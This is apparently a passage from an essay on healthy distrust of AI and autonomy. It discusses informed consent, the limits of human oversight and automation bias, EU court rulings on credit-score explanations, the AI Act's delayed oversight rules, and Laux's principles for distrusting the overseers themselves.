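The experimenters knew exactly when distrust was justified because they had chosen which advice would be wrong. But nobody used the advice to make decisions about real people. The tissue did not come from a patient, and the supposed AI had no owner who profited from its errors. These experiments therefore tested distrust of AI outputs but not distrust of AI usage practices.

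The polls measure opinions about companies and governments, but not the reasons for them. Someone who distrusts AI companies after reading a court judgment counts towards the 59 per cent just as much as someone who distrusts them after watching a video about secret sterilisation. Distrust is also not justified just because a majority shares it. The Rotterdam residents who objected to SyRI were a small group, but they had better reasons than many larger groups have had.

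Researchers could get closer to the question by keeping the system the same and varying only its use. Suppose they describe one health score, with the same tested accuracy, to three groups. The first group is told that a hospital uses it to invite patients for screening, the second that an insurer uses it to set premiums, and the third that the insurer does so under independent audits. Participants rate their distrust from 1 to 7. If all three groups average 4, people are reacting to the score or to the word "AI". If the averages are 2, 6 and 4, they are taking account of incentives and checks, as they should according to Baier's and Hardin's arguments.

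That would show whether people respond to relevant reasons, but not whether those reasons hold in a real case. Testing this would also require investigating the deployer. In the WISeR pilot, for instance, researchers could survey patients in all six states and compare their distrust with the results of an independent review of refusals. If distrust were highest where the companies refused valid claims most often, patients would seem to be noticing a real problem. If it were not, they might still be judging sensibly from the little they know.

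## 2023 to 2026: how distrust can serve autonomy through consent, refusal and oversight

Experiments and surveys can show how common distrust is and whether it makes people's answers more accurate. Paaßen and colleagues make the further claim that healthy distrust is a crucial part of using AI in a way that respects human autonomy. People are autonomous to the extent that they govern their own lives by their own reasons. Autonomy is therefore different from well-being. If an insurer secretly moved a customer to the policy that suited her best, she would benefit from a change she had not decided on.

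Resisting a machine does not in itself make a person autonomous. A customer who leaves her insurer because a rival's advertisements frightened her may be acting more on the rival's reasons than her own. Paaßen and colleagues argue that distrust can serve autonomy because it helps people give meaningful consent, prepares those who oversee AI systems to step in, and gives everyone time to deliberate.

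### Consent needs questions

Consent can make an act permissible that would otherwise be wrong. Surgery, for example, may be assault if the patient hasn't consented to it. In *Troubleshooting AI and Consent* (2020), Elizabeth Edenberg and Meg Leta Jones write that the spread of AI has made it harder to rely on consent to govern the use of data. They still think meaningful consent is possible under some conditions.

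Paaßen and colleagues draw on this work to argue that people can give informed consent to a use of AI only if they engage with it critically. They call healthy distrust a necessary, or at least helpful, part of that engagement. "Necessary" seems too strong, because a patient who trusts her surgeon completely can still understand the operation and agree to it, and a curious customer may ask good questions about her health score without being suspicious. But if Nguyen is right that trust is an attitude of not questioning, a trusting customer is more likely to sign without asking whether the score can raise her premium.

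*AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* discusses AI systems that change after people have agreed to use them, so that nobody can know at the time what they are agreeing to. People seem able to consent in other situations despite similar ignorance, even though it appears to make informed consent impossible. A surgical patient, for example, cannot know what her surgeon will find once she is under anaesthetic. It may still be reasonable for her to agree because a hospital, a regulator and the courts all limit what the surgeon may do while she is asleep. Character.AI's users had much less protection of this kind when the company put their chats up for sale.

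In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) argue that the law should require proof that people understood what they agreed to. Companies already test their own staff in online ethics courses and could test customers the same way. For example, an insurer might have to ask a customer whether the score can raise her premium, and could not go ahead if she answered incorrectly.

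This would be much better evidence of understanding than a ticked box, but understanding the score does not give her another insurer. The questions also take time. At three minutes each, twenty such requests a week would take her 52 hours a year. It would make sense to reserve the method for important decisions, and Frischmann and Rajtmajer identify five contexts where they think the case for it is strong.

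### An overseer who expects mistakes

Many organisations use AI on people without asking for their consent. Lawmakers often rely on human oversight instead, which means that a person supervises the system and can step in. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked when such a person can actually reduce the risks. They concluded that she needs:

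- the power to change what the system does or what follows from it
- enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what to do about it
- control over her own actions, which she may lose if she is exhausted or the work is very dull
- the intention to do the job properly

Paaßen and colleagues infer that overseers must at least anticipate failures, and therefore need some distrust. The conditions support the slightly weaker conclusion that an overseer has to know errors are possible and want to catch them. This doesn't require distrust, since a pilot can work through a checklist without distrusting the aircraft.

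Some wariness may still help, because people overseeing a good system easily stop checking it. Sterz and colleagues explain that *automation bias*, the habit of accepting a system's output instead of seeking information oneself, is most likely when the system is reliable. It is then reasonable to pay attention to other things, and people become careless after a long time without mishaps. If a clerk checks 100 health scores a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, she will come across an error about once every ten working days.

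An overseer who resolves to distrust a system is unlikely to keep doing so after seeing a thousand correct scores. Sterz and colleagues describe methods that depend less on her attitude, such as training her with deliberate errors or having her judge each case before she sees the system's answer. Stronger distrust could make her worse at the job, because people who trust a system too little override accurate or fair answers.

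She may also have reasons not to act on her doubts. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must prevent unfair hiring but also invite only the best candidates, two duties that may conflict. They add that people who must write a report whenever they overrule a system may let a doubtful answer stand. An insurer's clerk could easily face both conflicting duties and extra paperwork.

Even if the clerk does everything right, she mostly exercises her own autonomy. Her distrust protects customers from wrong scores, which can ruin someone's plans, but it gives customers no more say than before. She is also checking only whether the scores are accurate, not whether the insurer should use them.

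### Time to deliberate

Hesitation gives people time to learn about a new use of AI before they accept it. It protects them best if they can make the deployer wait too. A customer who puts off signing an insurance contract delays only her own contract, while the insurer goes on scoring everyone else. German employees can delay the software itself, because their employer generally needs the works council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor them.

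### Distrust without a way to act

A welfare applicant who distrusts a fraud score but has to submit to it gets the same decision as one who trusts it, so her distrust makes her no freer. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases where an overseer only seems able to influence a system, for instance because the stop button is broken or nobody considers what she says. People affected by a system have pseudo-options too, such as a complaints form that nobody reads.

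Distrust may still protect her judgment. If an authority's software labels her a likely fraudster, she may start to see herself that way, though she is less likely to if she distrusts the label. She then keeps her own reasons but cannot act on them. That has some value, but autonomy also requires some control over what happens to her.

### The burden of staying vigilant

People who can act on their distrust may have to do so constantly. A similar problem arose with privacy in July 2013. After newspapers had revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies, the German interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, told citizens to do more to protect their own communications, for example by encrypting them. This was good advice for anyone able to follow it, but it made everyone who sends emails responsible for resisting some of the best-equipped organisations in the world.

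Sociologists call this *responsibilisation*, meaning that individuals become responsible for a task that once belonged to someone else, often the state, or that nobody regarded as a task. *Consent as a Free Pass* (2019) argues that online platforms' consent forms harm people partly by "burdening them with decisions they cannot meaningfully make". HIIG's *Why data protection doesn’t protect data, but people* (2026) grants that privacy settings help people use the internet on their own terms, but holds that the main responsibility for data protection does not rest with users alone.

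The burden is heaviest for people with little time or money. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her insurer has overcharged her by €600, and it would take her ten hours to find out and get the money back. Her expected gain is €180. A retired customer may think this worth ten hours. A customer who has to take unpaid leave from a job that pays €20 an hour would lose €200, so she sensibly lets the matter go.

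If 1,000 customers are in her position, the insurer has probably overcharged about 300 of them and can keep €180,000. A €50,000 audit that found all the overcharges would be well worth the money, but no single customer could sensibly pay for one. This is a good reason not to leave vigilance to individuals, and Paaßen and colleagues accept that institutions and regulators often have to act instead. Some customers will still want to challenge a decision themselves, so it matters what the law lets them demand.

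### Two rulings on credit scores

A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan because of a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency explained its method in outline but kept the weight of each factor secret, and it argued that its business customers made the actual decisions.

EU data protection law restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. SCHUFA's argument would have exempted its scores from these restrictions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the lender would have to explain the decision without knowing how the score worked, while the agency, which did know, would not have to explain it.

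If a separate company calculated the health score and the insurer largely followed it, that company would have to obey the restrictions too. It would need a legal exception, which for health data usually means the customer's explicit consent. She could then give her side, contest the result and demand that a person review the decision. The ruling leaves some doubt about when a deployer draws "strongly" on a score. An insurer surely does if its clerks depart from the score in 2 cases out of 1,000, but the answer is less clear if they depart from it in 300.

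In February 2025, the Court ruled in an Austrian case on what people may learn about their scores. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit too weak. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

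An explanation of this kind can give a customer specific reasons for a vague unease. If her score is 20 per cent, she might learn that it would have been 12 per cent without her treatment for back pain. If she never had the treatment, she can have the mistake corrected. If she did, she knows what the insurer is charging her for, and can look for a company that ignores back pain or support a campaign to ban the practice.

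Neither ruling gives her a right to a premium set without regard to her health. The Dutch court rejected the law behind SyRI largely because nobody could verify how the system worked. An insurer that fully explained its score would have met that objection and could still charge her more.

### Explanation and oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act extends the right to an explanation to more decisions. Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, even if a human makes the final choice. A person who is seriously affected by such a decision, and believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give her this right. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental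 Rights* (2025) points out that she can also complain to the authorities that supervise AI products.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard an output or stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls it surprising that a law of this kind names the bias. Awareness is a modest aim, because most participants in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments noticed that the AI made mistakes and many still followed its wrong advice.

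These oversight rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but a law amending the Act entered into force six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 14 will now apply to Annex III systems, including those that price health insurance, from 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk AI built into products covered by EU safety law is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

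The status of Article 86 is less clear. It belongs to a later chapter of the Act and seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the amendment postponed the provisions that define the legal framework for those systems. A deployer could therefore answer a request for an explanation today by saying that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk yet. Until December 2027, the Court's rulings on data protection are a safer basis for such a request.

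Some systems may remain exempt for longer, because the Act has a grace period for high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply. Private companies can generally keep using such systems without complying until they change the design significantly. An insurer that introduced a score in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design might never have to comply.

The delay gives companies and regulators another 16 months to prepare, but deployers can keep using their systems in the meantime. Paaßen and colleagues want the opposite kind of delay, in which AI use is put on hold while people deliberate.

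### Distrusting the overseers

Once Article 14 applies, its effect will depend on how well the overseers do their work. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was involved. That trust is misplaced if the human cannot do the job. The subtitle of In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the same worry, that oversight may induce unwarranted trust rather than remedy the risks of AI.

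Laux distinguishes overseers who help make a decision from those who can only correct it later. In a benefits office, a caseworker who considers a fraud score before stopping a payment belongs to the first group, and an auditor who reviews stopped payments belongs to the second. Either may lack the necessary skill or have bad incentives. The incentives may be bad because the caseworker is short of time or the auditor wants the office to hire him again.

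Laux's remedy is to treat overseers as democracies treat officials. He takes up the idea of institutionalised distrust from Sztompka and Braithwaite, and condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six for the oversight of AI:

- **Justification:** an institution shows, if possible with tests, that its overseers can do what it expects of them.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they do not come to depend on one client.
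- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, in case one of them is biased or corrupt.
- **Limited powers:** no oversight body controls everything, and other bodies can check it.
- **Accountability in court and on appeal:** people can challenge a decision and the oversight that failed to prevent it.
- **Transparency:** the public can find out whether a human is really involved and how well the oversight works.

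Laux admits the principles can conflict. Frequent rotation gives auditors less time to learn how a complicated system works, so he suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of skill. It is also easier to test whether overseers prevent injuries than whether they prevent unfairness, because people disagree about what is fair.

How well the principle of collective decisions works depends on details such as the number of people involved. Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match when authorities use AI to identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Laux observes that two are too few if the aim is better judgment, and would add a third.

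To see why, suppose each officer misjudges one match in ten, independently of the others. If two officers must agree, they confirm only 1 per cent of false matches but reject 19 per cent of correct ones. Three officers who decide by majority misjudge 2.8 per cent of each kind. An innocent person is safer with the two who must agree, though the three make fewer mistakes overall if false and correct matches are equally common. In practice both arrangements would do worse, because all the officers see the same match from the same software and are likely to make the same mistakes.

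Paaßen and colleagues want overseers to distrust the AI system, while Laux wants institutions to distrust the overseers. The proposals complement each other, since an overseer who has grown careless will not notice it herself. Laux's proposal also does more to reduce the burden of vigilance, because rotating auditors protect even claimants who have never heard of them.

But most of Laux's principles concern how well people oversee a system, not whether an institution should have it. The principle of justification comes closest to that question, and Laux sees much merit in Ben Green's proposal that public bodies write a report justifying a system before they introduce it. Laux wrote mainly about public institutions and worked from drafts of the AI Act, so a private insurer could comply with the final law and still ignore several of his principles.

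### Who can end a check

A check protects people only as long as it lasts, so it matters who can end it. Suppose a state approves a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the system's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

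Starting with strict checks and relaxing them as evidence accumulates is sensible, but 100 patients provide limited evidence. A system that makes a serious mistake with 3 per cent of patients has about a 5 per cent chance of making none in the first 100. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, a hospital could rule out a rate above 0.6 per cent with about 95 per cent confidence.

Checking a weekly sample may be a slow way to find rare problems. Suppose the system gets one prescription in 200 wrong and a physician checks 20 a week. The physician would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding a mistake in any given week, and would take ten weeks on average to find the first one. This may be acceptable for acne if the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, but it would be much too slow for drugs that can kill.

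A patient who distrusts the system can see a doctor instead, but she cannot keep the physician's approval once the pilot passes the stage that requires it. The state, which approved the plan, is better placed to insist on stricter checks. It could make each step depend on the number of mistakes as well as the number of patients, so that the checks loosen only when there is less reason for distrust.

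The same question arises when outsiders check the companies that develop AI models. Suppose a company lets evaluators from several independent organisations work on its premises, with much the same access as its employees. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can remove confidential information from them.

By Laux's principles, this is an improvement on a company examining only itself, because evaluators from different organisations can notice different things and the company gives up some control over what the public learns. The redactions are harder to judge, because a reader cannot tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or the most worrying result unless the evaluators are allowed to say how much the omission matters.

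These evaluators have access like that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but not the same authority. A bank cannot send its examiners away, because their powers come from the law. The evaluators need the company's agreement to be there, and unless their contract prevents it, the company can end the arrangement or decline to renew it. The evaluators could then tell the public, which would embarrass the company but would not restore their access.

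A law could take this decision away from AI companies by requiring them to admit evaluators chosen by a public authority. Companies also cannot cancel the rights from the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings, because those rights come from EU law. Lawmakers can weaken or postpone such checks, as the EU did with Article 14, but they have to do it in public, and citizens who object can vote against them.
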